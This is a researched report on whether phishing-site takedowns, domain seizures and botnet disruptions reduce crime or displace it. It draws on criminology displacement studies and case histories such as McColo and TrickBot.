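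Two other cases in the review come close to complete displacement. From 1971 all new cars in England had to have steering locks. The share of new cars stolen fell to about a third of its earlier level, but the risk to older cars almost doubled, and the researchers concluded that this increase had offset the fall. In New York, 100 extra police officers reduced crime in one precinct, but crime in a neighbouring area rose enough to cancel out the reduction.

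*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Many of these checked for more than one form of displacement, for a total of 572 tests. Researchers saw signs of displacement in 26% of the tests and of diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the counts for each form.

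| Form | Tests | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The 26% is a share of tests. It doesn't mean that 26% of the prevented crime came back. In 13 studies with enough data to calculate a weighted displacement quotient, displacement was smaller on average than the direct benefit.

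Overall, the review found diffusion about as likely as displacement, and criminologists often summarise it that way. But this result depends on the spatial tests, which make up almost half of the table. In the other 300 tests, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. The reassuring result is therefore strongest for spatial displacement, the form that matters least online. The table also leaves out new offenders who replace old ones, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in rented fraud tools.

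Later reviews focused on policing. In 2011 Bowers and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations of police operations in small areas and found diffusion at least as likely as displacement. Diffusion was most likely when police tried to solve the underlying problem instead of just adding patrols. In 2012 Anthony Braga and colleagues reviewed policing of hot spots, the small areas where crime is most concentrated. Crime fell in 20 of 25 tests, and the 13 studies with data on surrounding areas showed a small diffusion of benefits on average. In 2014 Cody Telep and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about larger areas.

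These reviews agree partly because they include some of the same studies. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that researchers may miss displacement if offenders move somewhere without data or switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. If a burglar had taken up phishing after a crackdown, these studies would have counted the burglaries as prevented and missed the phishing.

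### Why small studies miss thin displacement

Researchers can miss displacement even when they look in the right place. In *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* (1995), Weisburd and Green looked for it in data from Minneapolis, where police had doubled or tripled patrols at 55 hot spots and left them unchanged at another 55. Calls to the police about crime fell by 19% at the hot spots with extra patrols and by 6% at the others. Police officers often complained that crime was just moving round the corner.

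Weisburd and Green checked the two blocks around each hot spot where calls had fallen significantly. One of these hot spots had 49 fewer calls than the year before, a large change for such a small place. The surrounding blocks had 1,116 calls a year. If all 49 had moved there, the total would have risen by about 4%, and two yearly totals of that size can easily differ by 40 by chance. So even if the crackdown had displaced every call, the data would have looked much the same.

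A wider buffer makes this worse, because the same 49 calls are harder to detect in a larger total, but a narrower one misses offenders who go further. Many of the Minneapolis buffers also overlapped, so an increase in one could have come from either of two hot spots. Displacement and diffusion can also cancel each other out. If ten burglars move into a neighbourhood and ten others leave because they expect the police there next, the count stays the same.

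Weisburd and Green concluded that studies of this kind are biased towards finding no displacement. A small study that reports no significant displacement often couldn't have detected it. Pooling many such studies reduces chance variation, but it doesn't correct the bias if they all used buffers that were too small.

### Bogotá

A much larger experiment can detect a small effect. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports one from Bogotá, where in 2016 the city let researchers randomise policing across 1,919 street segments, each the stretch of street between two intersections. For eight months, police nearly doubled their patrol time on 756 segments, from 92 minutes a day to about 169. The city also assigned 201 segments to extra services, such as better street lighting and rubbish collection, and 75 of these got the extra patrols as well.

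The researchers had crime data for every street in the city. They compared streets at different distances from the extra policing and found signs of an effect within 250 metres but not beyond, so they could use the more distant streets as a control.

The patrols and services together prevented an estimated 101 reported crimes on the treated streets, but crime on nearby streets rose by an estimated 914. Almost all of the increase came from the patrols, which added about 0.017 crimes per street on some 52,000 streets, or roughly one for every 60 streets over eight months. At that rate, 600 neighbouring streets would have ten extra crimes, and researchers studying only those streets would almost certainly fail to detect the increase.

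| Type of crime | Estimated change across the city |
|---|---|
| All reported crime | +813 |
| Property crime | +990 |
| Violent crime | −177 |
| Homicides and sexual assaults (part of violent crime) | −60 |

None of these changes was statistically significant on its own. The evidence for a difference between property and violent crime was somewhat stronger, as chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Blattman and colleagues suggest that someone who steals for money still wants it after a police car passes and steals somewhere else, while someone about to start a fight may calm down.

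The published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), concludes that the data rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%. This is weaker evidence against the interventions than it sounds, because at the control streets' average rate, all 882 treated streets together would have had only about 650 reported crimes in those eight months, less than 2% of the city's total. The 95% confidence interval for the overall effect runs from 914 fewer crimes to 1,926 more, so it includes a larger reduction than eliminating all crime on the treated streets would produce. The estimated spillover also depends on the method, since the increase disappeared when the researchers counted how many treated streets were nearby instead of just recording whether there were any.

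The Bogotá study weakens the case that benefits usually spread, though it doesn't prove that property crime moved. Blattman and colleagues point out that the typical earlier study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and that some reported effects on neighbouring streets with implausible certainty. Of the nine better studies with more than 15 control areas, six found signs of diffusion and three found signs of displacement.

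They also list other cases that go against the consensus. A large policing trial in Medellín found small direct effects and no evidence of benefits for nearby streets. In Mexico, drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities after enforcement increased. When police in India set up checkpoints for drunk drivers, the drivers took other roads. But round-the-clock police guards in parts of London and Buenos Aires did not seem to push crime elsewhere.

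The results in Jersey City and Bogotá may differ partly because the police acted differently. In Jersey City they made many arrests and stayed in two small areas. In Bogotá they spent more time on patrol but made no more arrests than usual, so the extra policing didn't take more offenders off the streets. A takedown without arrests is more like the policing in Bogotá in this respect.

### Which findings carry over to online fraud

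Distance explains much of the low spatial displacement found in street crime. Offenders in Jersey City stayed put because they lived there, knew people there and might have been hurt elsewhere. A fraudster who loses a website in one country can rent a server in another without moving, and is unlikely to face violence from rivals for doing so. The street findings are therefore a poor guide to how often fraudsters will move to a new domain or host.

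The evidence about motives applies better to fraud. Fraud is committed for money, and in Bogotá property crime was the type that seemed to move. Interviews with burglars also suggest that committed offenders are persistent. Hesseling reports a British study of 128 imprisoned burglars, about half of whom had at some point failed to complete a burglary. Of these, 43% said they committed it elsewhere, 41% said they gave up at least for a while, and the rest said it depended on the circumstances. In a Dutch study, 72% of burglars who had failed to get into a house chose another one. Prisoners are probably more committed than the average offender, so these displacement figures may be too high for offenders in general.

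Offenders' commitment can affect displacement more than the type of crime does. When police and residents acted against street prostitution in Finsbury Park in London, it almost disappeared, with little sign that it had moved elsewhere. Many of the women had been coming in by train for the day, and they stopped. A similar effort in another part of London displaced the trade because the women there depended on it much more. A phishing service probably has both casual and committed customers, and a takedown might deter the casual ones while the others look for a new supplier.

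Displaced offenders may also succeed less often with their new methods. After 1,300 London post offices installed security screens, successful robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Some robbers switched to threatening staff with guns through the screen, and these attempts failed more often. Fraudsters who have to use an inferior kit could also fail more often, and a researcher who counted only attempts would miss that benefit.

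These measures can work online if researchers choose a suitable buffer. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says the quotient can be used for any form of displacement, provided that the areas are logically related, similar in size and free of contamination. For a phishing service, the buffer could be rival services that its customers could easily use. The control could be a type of fraud that follows the same general trends but needs different skills. Researchers should choose both before the takedown, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick whichever comparison gives a clear answer.

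Thin displacement is likely to be an even bigger problem online than it was in Minneapolis. Suppose police close a phishing service that had 2,000 victims a month, and all its customers move to rival services that already had 100,000 victims a month between them. If those customers are as successful as before, the total number of victims stays the same. But the rivals' total rises by only 2%, which ordinary monthly variation could easily hide.

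## Measurements of phishing-site removal and domain seizure

Phishing sites are easier to study than most online crime because researchers can repeatedly check whether a fake bank page is still online. They have good figures on how long sites last and who removes them, but know much less about what phishers do next or how many people lose money in the meantime.

### How long a phishing site lasts

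For *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007), Moore and Clayton tracked 1,695 ordinary phishing sites over eight weeks in early 2007. The sites came from PhishTank, a public list of suspected phishing pages. Their software visited each site twice an hour and compared the page with the version from its first visit. If a site stopped responding, the software kept trying for at least 48 hours, because a hacked server can fail temporarily.

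The sites stayed up for an average of 62 hours after the first report, but the median was 20 hours. One lasted over 17 weeks, and a few sites like that can raise the average considerably.

The lifetimes fitted a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. If the logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

median = e^μ, and mean = e^(μ + σ²/2).

With the fitted values of μ = 3.01 and σ = 1.47, the median is about 20 hours and the mean about 60. In Moore and Clayton's explanation, a removal depends on several separate things going right. Somebody has to notice the site, the hosting company has to know what to do about phishing, and the bank may need a contact in the right country. A site can stay up for weeks if several of these go wrong.

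On the fitted curve, the 28% of sites that lasted more than two days account for about 80% of the total time phishing sites spent online. So removing the typical site in 10 hours instead of 20 would achieve much less than finding the sites everyone had missed.

These lifetimes have two opposing biases. Moore and Clayton measured from the first report, so they missed any time a site was online before that. They also excluded sites that were already gone when they first checked, which removed the fastest takedowns from the sample.

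Some hosts removed phishing sites much faster than others. The median removal time was 7 hours on Yahoo's free web hosting and 38 hours on by.ru, another free host. But phishers on the two hosts tended to impersonate different companies, so those companies, rather than the hosts, may have caused some of the delay.

### Gangs that could afford to lose sites

About half of the PhishTank reports in those weeks were about a single operation, the rock-phish gang. Those 18,680 reports involved just 421 domains, because the gang put a different link in each email. It also kept its domains separate from the hacked machines that visitors connected to, so when a hosting company cleaned one machine, the domains switched to another.

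During the study, the gang introduced a more elaborate version called fast-flux, which kept moving each domain between hacked machines and used up hundreds of them a week. This made removing the machines almost pointless, so defenders had to persuade the registrar to suspend the domain.

| Type of phishing | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary site | 62 hours | 20 hours |
| Rock-phish domain | 95 hours | 55 hours |
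| Fast-flux domain | 196 hours | 111 hours |

Moore and Clayton also compared how many machines and domains the gang lost each day with how many it added. The correlation was 0.74 for machines, which the gang seems to have replaced as it lost them, but only 0.34 for domains. The gang kept buying new domains while the old ones still worked, perhaps because spam filters had started to block the old names. Counting every new domain as a response to a takedown would therefore have overestimated displacement.

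The hosts and registrars didn't seem to be working together, since there was almost no correlation between the days when hosts removed machines and the days when registrars removed domains. All of the gang's sites went down together only once, when the servers that directed browsers to them failed.

When the gang started buying domains under .hk (Hong Kong) and .cn (China), the domains lasted much longer in the first month than they did later, apparently because the registrars hadn't dealt with this kind of phishing before. During that month, displacement to a new supplier left people exposed to each site for longer.

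### What faster removal would have saved

Moore and Clayton estimated the number of victims from visitor statistics that some hacked websites had left public. Only 20 sites had usable daily figures. A few phishers had also left the stolen details where anyone could read them. Of the 414 entries, 200 looked real and the rest were obvious fakes.

From this they estimated that a site removed within a day of the first report had about 18 victims, with eight more for each extra day. A site with the average lifetime would have about 30. They expected roughly 9,300 fake bank sites a year and used the research company Gartner's figure of $572 per victim to estimate that ordinary phishing sites caused losses of $160 million a year.

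On the same assumptions, removing every site after exactly one day would have cut losses by 40%, to about $96 million. This estimate is rough, and the average behind it excludes one site that drew more than 500 responses in a single day. It also assumes that phishers wouldn't react. If they had put up two-thirds more sites to make up for the shorter lifetimes, there would have been as many victims as before.

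Some of the delay arose because removal firms didn't share their lists of phishing sites with competitors. The firms said that they took sites down within hours, while Moore and Clayton kept measuring days. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, the researchers' summary of a 2008 paper, attributes the difference to this lack of sharing. A firm could know about a site that impersonated another firm's client and do nothing. Sites that the responsible firm never heard about lasted about five days longer, and those it heard about late lasted two days longer. Moore told Harvard Magazine, in *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, that more than a third of pages impersonating banks were unknown to the firm hired to remove them.

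The researchers estimated that this lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. That is about twice what they had estimated a year earlier for all losses to ordinary phishing sites, which suggests how uncertain both figures are. The delays are much better evidence than either dollar estimate.

Eric Olson, a vice-president at the security company Cyveillance, replied that forced sharing would backfire. He argued that the best firms had spent heavily on finding sites and would invest in something else if they had to give the results to weaker competitors. That could happen, but the banks were paying for the service and could have paid for shared data too.

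### Sites that come back

Around 2009, most phishing pages were on hacked websites, and deleting the page doesn't repair the website. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evil Searching*, which summarises a 2009 paper by Moore and Clayton, reports that attackers hacked about 10% of the machines hosting these sites again within four weeks and 20% within six months. The researchers counted only new attacks that came at least a week after the first. In 83% of the repeat attacks, the new page was in a different folder, which suggests that a different attacker had broken in.

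Some attackers used search engines to find vulnerable websites. Where visitor records contained such searches, attackers hacked nearly half of the machines again within six months, though those websites may have been less secure to begin with. Phishing sites on PhishTank's public list were slightly less likely to be hacked again, so the list seems to have helped owners more than attackers, despite worries that such lists would lead other criminals to the same machines.

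People who carry out takedowns told Hutchings and colleagues about similar problems. One removal firm said 10% to 15% of phishing sites reappeared in the same place within a week. One hosting company rarely saw this happen. It told customers how to fix the security weakness before it put their websites back online.

The interviewees saw offenders move to new places more often than they saw them change methods. Nearly all of them used the term "whack-a-mole", and new phishing sites could appear within minutes or hours. One firm saw offenders move to hosts that were slow to answer removal requests. Estimates of how often phishers used techniques to frustrate removal ranged from under 5% to 25% of cases. One firm said that if offenders were learning new techniques from takedowns, they were learning very slowly.

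Two removal firms said that once they began taking down sites that impersonated a client, the offenders eventually switched to another brand or another type of scam. This is a success for the client, which may have paid only for its own protection. The targeted organisations also tended to ignore sites that didn't use their name, such as those recruiting people to launder stolen money, even when removing those sites would have helped the whole industry.

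The one report of a wider benefit was a police officer's recollection that the operators of similar sites voluntarily took them offline after a well-publicised arrest and takedown. Nobody seems to have checked how long those sites stayed down.

Hutchings and colleagues concluded that the police were much worse at takedowns than the specialist firms, which had more practice and knew how each host wanted requests submitted. They suggested that police set up a specialist unit or hire a firm, and that ideally a randomised trial would compare the two. Such a trial would be more useful if it followed the offenders to their next site.

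### What happens to seized domains

After seizing a domain, the authorities or companies involved have to stop the old owner from getting it back. In *Cracking the Wall of Confinement*, Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues (2019) used six years of internet records to follow 625,692 seized domains. More than 14% of those seized in the previous ten months were already back on the market. The attacker behind one domain seized in 2012 had regained control of it by 2017.

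A seized domain can go back on sale when its registration expires, unless someone renews it or puts a lasting block on it. Seizures by registrars such as GoDaddy and Namecheap rarely lasted more than a year, while those by the FBI and Microsoft tended to last much longer.

A domain that goes back on sale doesn't necessarily return to a criminal. The researchers found 4,418 domains that had been seized more than once, and about 340 of them appeared to have been re-registered between seizures. That is a tiny share of the total, but the count leaves out any domain that criminals recovered and then kept.

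Some of the organisations in charge of seized domains also made mistakes. The Conficker Working Group, which was set up to fight a computer worm, let three of its own domains expire, which gave their new owners control over the traffic of more than 30,000 seized domains. Outdated settings on a domain that the FBI had seized also allowed the researchers to take it over.

Most of this evidence is about botnets rather than phishing. About 65% of the domains had the random-looking names that botnets automatically generate, and the authorities seized most of those before criminals had used them. An old botnet address can still be valuable because infected computers may keep trying to contact it. A phisher has less reason to recover an old domain that browsers already block when a new one costs a dollar. Booters have a reputation to protect, and *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) found that 25 of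 the 48 that police seized in one operation came back, half of them within 19 hours.

### When a supplier changes its rules

A registry runs each domain ending, such as .com or .cn. If a registry makes registration harder or more expensive, the change affects all of its criminal customers at once and from a known date. Researchers can then check whether criminal registrations fall under that ending and rise under others.

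In December 2009 China's registry began to require paper applications with identity and business documents for .cn domains. The number of new spam domains under .cn fell sharply, and spammers turned to Russia's .ru instead. The new rules worked for .cn, but the move to .ru offset at least part of the benefit. Domain counts can't measure how much, because a spammer can send the same number of emails with fewer domains. The fall under .cn also wasn't permanent, as more than 10,000 .cn domains appeared on phishing lists in 2022.

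The second case is Freenom, a company that gave away domains under .tk, .ml and some other endings. Phishers used these domains heavily until Freenom stopped free registrations in January 2023. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) collected about 690,000 phishing domains between July 2021 and October 2024 for *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*. The table shows totals from their counts for the ten most common endings.

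| Domain ending | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (ten months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| .tk and .ml (Freenom) | 30,188 | 4,341 | 109 |
| .top | 23,404 | 33,240 | 22,302 |
| .shop | 4,322 | 8,455 | 15,896 |
| .cn | 10,032 | 3,627 | 8,939 |
| .com, .xyz, .online, .net and .info | 118,437 | 82,709 | 51,627 |
| All ten | 186,383 | 132,372 | 98,873 |

Phishing domains under Freenom's .tk and .ml endings fell to 4,341 in 2023. There would have been about 24,700 if they had fallen by 18%, as phishing domains under the other eight endings did.

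The change in the total is harder to interpret. Together, .top and .shop gained about 14,000 phishing domains in 2023, a little over half of what the Freenom endings lost. Domains under both cost about a dollar, so they would be natural substitutes for Freenom's free ones. But the total across all ten endings fell by 54,000, about twice the loss at Freenom. If phishers had replaced each free domain with a cheap one and nothing else had changed, the total would have stayed the same.

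The impersonated brands also suggest that much of the growth came from somewhere else. Almost half of the phishing domains impersonating Ozon, a Russian online shop, were under .tk, and phishing against Ozon declined over the period. Phishers impersonating the US Postal Service used .top most often, and those sites multiplied from 2023. The people who had impersonated Ozon may have switched to the Postal Service, but it is at least as likely that different phishers had found a scam that worked.

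Lim and colleagues describe phishing moving from Freenom to .cn, but their own figures fit this poorly. Phishing under .cn fell by almost two-thirds in the year after Freenom stopped giving domains away, and it was higher in 2022 than in the ten months of 2024. They also cite a report by the consultancy Interisle, which found that phishing under country-code domains in general increased after Freenom's change.

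About a third of the phishing domains were outside the ten most common endings, so phishers could have spread across hundreds of other endings without appearing in the table. They could also have stopped using their own domains, since many website services give each customer a subdomain, an address that ends in the service's own domain. Lim and colleagues excluded such services from their main analysis. This removed only about 1,000 domains, but one such domain can host thousands of phishing pages. If Freenom's former customers moved to free subdomains, the move would appear in the domain count as a fall in phishing.

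Freenom's decision almost eliminated phishing on its own domains, and the number of phishing domains elsewhere didn't rise enough to offset the drop. These data can't show whether fewer people fell for phishing.

### Phishing sites in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies seem to disagree widely about how long phishing sites last, mainly because they start and stop measuring at different points. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that sites often last less than 24 hours before someone blocks the domain, but this figure comes from a 2020 study. A blocked site also stays online for anyone whose browser or phone doesn't use the blocklist. Lim and colleagues found that domains remained registered for an average of 11.5 days after detection, although a host may have deleted the phishing page long before then.

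*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) measures the time before detection. It covers 1.16 million domains used for all kinds of attacks, not only phishing.

| Source | Start of the clock | End of the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton | First report | Page removed | Median 20 hours, mean 62 hours |
| Lim and colleagues | Detection | Domain deregistered | Mean 11.5 days |
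| *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* | Registration | First seen by a malware-checking service | Median 60 days |

These figures don't show whether takedowns have become faster or slower since 2007. The 60 days may include time when criminals had registered a domain but weren't using it, so a site was not necessarily robbing people for two months. About 30% of the malicious domains were identified within a week of registration, and 7% within a day, which leaves little time to stop them in advance.

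Phishers also seem to register more of their own domains now. According to Lim and colleagues, phishers had registered 66% of the phishing domains and hacked the rest. The true share may be higher, because half of the supposedly hacked domains were less than three months old at detection, which is very young for a legitimate business's website. The researchers classified domains mostly by their names, so a domain that a phisher registered under an ordinary name could easily be misclassified as hacked.

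A domain that a phisher registered is a better target for enforcement, because suspending it doesn't hurt an innocent owner. But phishers can buy domains in bulk and keep some in reserve. Lim and colleagues identified 8% of phishing domains as bulk purchases, counting only similar names registered at the same time through the same company. Companies in the Alibaba group, which advertised discounts for bulk buyers, sold the most.

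In the 2026 study, four registrars (Gname, Dynadot, NameSilo and Namecheap) accounted for more than 36% of malicious domains, and the top ten for 59%. The study concludes that stricter rules at these ten could substantially reduce the number of domains attackers register. They probably would at first, but the other 41% came from 4,464 registrars, many of which would presumably welcome new customers. Large registrars will also have many criminal customers simply because of their size. Some have had this problem for years. *Criminal Use of Domain Names* (Cybercrime Information Center, 2019) listed Namecheap among several heavily abused registrars that offered bulk registration at prices attractive to criminals.

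AI website builders may make domain counts even less informative. They create a site from a written description, and many also host it on a subdomain of the builder's own address, so a phisher doesn't need to register a domain or hack a server. Lim and colleagues' filter would probably have removed such pages from the count. Their data also end in October 2024, and you can't tell from a domain name whether AI made the page.

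Builders make enforcement easier in one way, because a single company can delete all the pages. Moore and Clayton found in 2007 that phishing pages on free hosting had shorter average lifetimes than others, probably because a host can delete a free page as soon as it suspects abuse without upsetting a paying customer. Phishing pages on free AI builder accounts could also be short-lived, if the companies look for phishing.

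### What these counts leave out about victims

A phishing site does no harm if nobody visits it, however long it stays up. Most victims in the 2000s arrived through spam, so *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, by Moore, Clayton and Stern, matched a week of new phishing sites from September 2008 with the emails that advertised them. The data covered 4,084 ordinary sites and 120 fast-flux domains.

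| Measure | Ordinary phishing | Fast-flux phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 97% | 3% |
| Total time online | 68% | 32% |
| Volume of spam | 32% | 68% |

Someone who removed every ordinary site that week could have reported a 97% success rate while missing two-thirds of the spam. The volume of spam probably tracks the number of victims more closely than a count of sites does, though it is an imperfect measure of harm because filters stop much of it and some emails are more convincing than others.

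The emails also showed that ordinary phishing sites had been online for longer than the reports indicated. Those in the spam records lasted an average of 52 hours from the first report, but 134 hours from the first report or email, whichever came earlier. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 75% of victims may reach a phishing site before blocklists include it. A takedown can therefore seem fast when timed from the first report but still come too late for most victims.

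Even so, late removal had some value. Among sites still online a week after detection, phishers sent new spam for 35% of the ordinary ones and 75% of the fast-flux ones. Removing those sites protected anyone who would have clicked the links in the later emails, unless the phishers sent those people a link to another site. Moore and colleagues followed sites rather than gangs, so they couldn't tell how often that happened.

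Removing a site also does not protect people who have already entered their passwords. Some of the organisations that Hutchings and colleagues interviewed left low-risk phishing sites alone and concentrated on catching criminals when they tried to use the stolen logins. This protects customers wherever the phishing page was hosted, but a domain count does not measure that protection.

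## Case histories of botnet disruption

The operator of a botnet can send spam from thousands of infected computers, copy the passwords their owners type, or rent the computers to other criminals. A few control servers often direct the whole network, so police can disable it in an afternoon by removing the right ones. A takedown in 2008 cut the world's spam by more than half overnight, but the spam was back within about four months.

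Most well-documented botnets predate today's AI tools. They matter for AI-enabled fraud mainly because they supply it with material such as stolen data. For example, one criminal had Claude analyse logs of stolen data, which are a typical product of infected computers.

### How a takedown cuts off a botnet

Researchers start by mapping the network. They run the malware on an isolated computer, record which addresses it contacts, then block those addresses to see what it tries next. Old DNS records can reveal other domains that have pointed to the same servers.

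Police and companies then have to take over all of these addresses at about the same time, often with court orders in several countries. They seize some and redirect the traffic from others, which also lets them count the infected computers. Sometimes they then send a command that deletes the malware, because an infection can otherwise last for years. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) studied computers that were still infected with the Conficker worm six years after it first spread.

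Seizing only some of a botnet's control addresses can achieve almost nothing. Suppose each infected computer has a list of ten addresses and tries them in turn for instructions. If police seize nine, every computer can still reach the tenth, where the operator can leave a new list and so keep control of them all.

Some malware has a backup for when its whole list of addresses fails. Later versions of Conficker generated 50,000 possible addresses a day, and the operator needed only one of them. Defenders had to work out the formula and register the addresses first, as Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues recount in *Beheading Hydras* (2013). In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected computers pass orders to each other, so there is no central server to seize. Sality, a botnet of this type, had up to a million computers at its peak. Authorities led by the US redirected its traffic on August 31, 2026,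 according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026).

Operators can also get around a takedown without technical skill. Those behind Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 computers, bribed a registrar to return their domains.

### McColo and the return of spam

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of six major botnets. Complaints about it had no effect until the Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both cut it off on November 11, 2008.

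Google (2009) recorded a 70% drop in spam. Spam then grew by 156% between November and January. If Google measured that growth from the low point, spam had returned to about 77% of its earlier level by January. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dates the full recovery to the second half of March.

The shutdown almost certainly caused the drop, and the evidence for this is clearer than in most botnet cases. When McColo got back online for a few hours through another provider, the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus saw McColo's botnets sending spam again.

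It is harder to tell how much the McColo shutdown helped people. Spamhaus measured a fall in spam of about 60%, but other reports ranged from 5% to 90%, probably because some organisations counted only the spam that got past their first filters. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider rejected up to 900,000 emails a day because they were sent to addresses that didn't exist, and afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day. Much of the spam that disappeared would therefore never have reached anyone.

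Later shutdowns of hosting companies had shorter effects. After 3FN went offline in 2009, spam recovered in less than a month, and after Real Host it took two days, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Spammers may have adapted, since Google saw signs that they were rebuilding their botnets to survive another shutdown like McColo's. But McColo was also the largest takedown up to then, and a smaller one would probably have had a shorter effect even if spammers had learned nothing.

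### Domains that takedowns missed

Nadji and colleagues examined Microsoft's operations against the Kelihos botnet in 2011 and against a Zeus botnet and the address service 3322.org in 2012. They looked up which servers the domains in the court orders had pointed to in the previous week, then listed every other domain that had pointed to the same servers. Many of these could have belonged to innocent customers of the same host, so the researchers picked out the ones that known malware contacted or that had a bad reputation. Finally, they used records from a large North American internet provider to compare how often computers looked up the domains in each group.

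Of the three operations, the one against 3322.org missed the most malware-linked traffic. Computers looked up malware-linked domains on the same servers almost 14 times as often as the domains Microsoft had redirected. Because Microsoft had taken over the service's address system, it was also reliably directing traffic to malicious domains it hadn't spotted. In the other two cases, Microsoft had caught most of the malware-linked traffic, although domains with a bad reputation still drew two to six times as many lookups as those it had taken. Some of these domains may have belonged to unrelated criminals using the same host.

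In 2013, the researchers also tested 45 active botnets and concluded that seizing domains alone would probably disable 42 of them, since their malware had no peer-to-peer or address-generating backup. Jason Passwaters of the security company Intel 471 said in 2020 that botnets had been much easier to disrupt ten years earlier, because criminals study takedowns and build their networks to withstand them.

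Nadji and colleagues judged the Kelihos operation largely successful because the botnet's domains stopped working. But the malware had a peer-to-peer backup, and new versions of Kelihos soon appeared. In *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues estimate that the concentration of computers sending spam was 32% higher six weeks after the takedown. Both studies can be right, because spammers who lose one botnet can rent another.

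### Twelve takedowns compared

Edwards and colleagues used 127 billion messages sent over ten years to a spam trap, a set of email addresses that nobody had ever published or used. They calculated how many IP addresses were sending spam per customer at 260 internet providers in 60 countries. They then modeled each week's figure, predicting it mainly from the previous week's, and estimated how far it departed from that prediction in the weeks after each takedown.

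| Method | Operations | Change after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting communications | McColo, Waledac, Coreflood, Kelihos (twice), Grum, Virut | Between −4% and +114%, with increases in six of seven |
| Seizing servers | Bredolab (with an arrest), Rustock | −17% and −14% |
| Taking over control servers | Mariposa | +35% |
| Arrest only | Hermes-Carberp | +9% |
| Voluntary closure | Spamit.com | +6% |

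Spam fell in the first week after six of the twelve events, but after six weeks it was lower in only three cases, including both server seizures. If those three cases were a random draw from the twelve events, they would include both seizures about one time in 22.

That evidence is only suggestive, because both seizures took place between October 2010 and March 2011, around the start of a long decline in spam. Edwards and colleagues think other measures probably caused most of the decline. Email filters had improved, and in 2011 Visa tightened its rules for merchants after researchers found that a handful of banks processed most payments for goods advertised by spam. Several takedowns also came so close together that the model couldn't separate their effects.

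The McColo result is another reason for caution. The model gives a 45% increase in the number of computers sending spam six weeks after the shutdown, when Google was still filtering far less spam than before. Edwards and colleagues counted computers while Google counted messages, and a single spam trap may receive spam from only some of the gangs. Neither figure measures how many people lost money.

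The study also found that six weeks after the Grum takedown, spam had fallen in South America and risen elsewhere. It suggests that botnets may migrate, which would be spatial displacement, but it didn't test this. With twelve events and dozens of countries, some large increases would also occur by chance.

### Malware delivery before and after police action

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) looks directly at how operators spread their malware. It uses records of 81.5 million downloads by 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016. Police acted against three operations during that year.

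Police redirected traffic from Dridex, malware that stole bank logins, between October and December 2015, but it kept using more servers and domains until the end of February 2016, in as many as 35 countries. Its use of servers grew especially in the US and Britain, which were leading the action against it. Ife and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been retaliating. This is possible, but the data begin after police had arrested one operator and redirected some traffic, so there is no normal period for comparison. Police may also have redirected the servers that controlled infected computers but not those that spread the malware.

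In December 2015, police and companies seized servers belonging to the Dorkbot botnet and redirected its traffic. Its use of servers dropped briefly, but it had always fluctuated so much that the drop may have been normal variation. Downloads hardly changed. Dorkbot's operators moved between main servers in different countries both before and after the takedown.

The third case looks more like a success. In November 2015, Russian police arrested people behind Dyre, another program for stealing bank logins, and seized equipment. Downloads of Upatre, the malware that installed Dyre on victims' computers, fell sharply over the following weeks. Ife and colleagues couldn't establish what connected the arrests to the decline, and their records contained almost no Dyre downloads. From April 2016, Upatre's operators used a different set of domains and a wider range of other malware to spread it.

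Dyre itself didn't return, but a similar program called TrickBot appeared in 2016. The US Treasury later described TrickBot as having evolved from Dyre.

### TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot

By 2020 criminals were using TrickBot to get ransomware onto company networks. In October of that year Microsoft obtained a court order against TrickBot's servers because it feared attacks on the coming US election. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 servers they had first identified. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled all but one, bringing the total to 120 of 128. Microsoft could find a new server and get it offline in under three hours.

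New versions of TrickBot appeared within 48 hours of the first action against it, according to Computer Weekly's *Resilient Trickbot down but not yet knocked out*. Intel 471's *That was quick* later reported that the botnet had resumed normal operations. By mid-2021 the gang behind it had taken on two more groups to spread its malware, as Villadsen and Hammond describe in *Trickbot rising*.

Microsoft argued that the operators were spending their time setting up new servers instead of launching new attacks, and that they had turned to a rival gang for help. If so, the campaign may have protected people during the election even though TrickBot survived. The size of that benefit is unknown because Microsoft published a count of servers but not of attacks.

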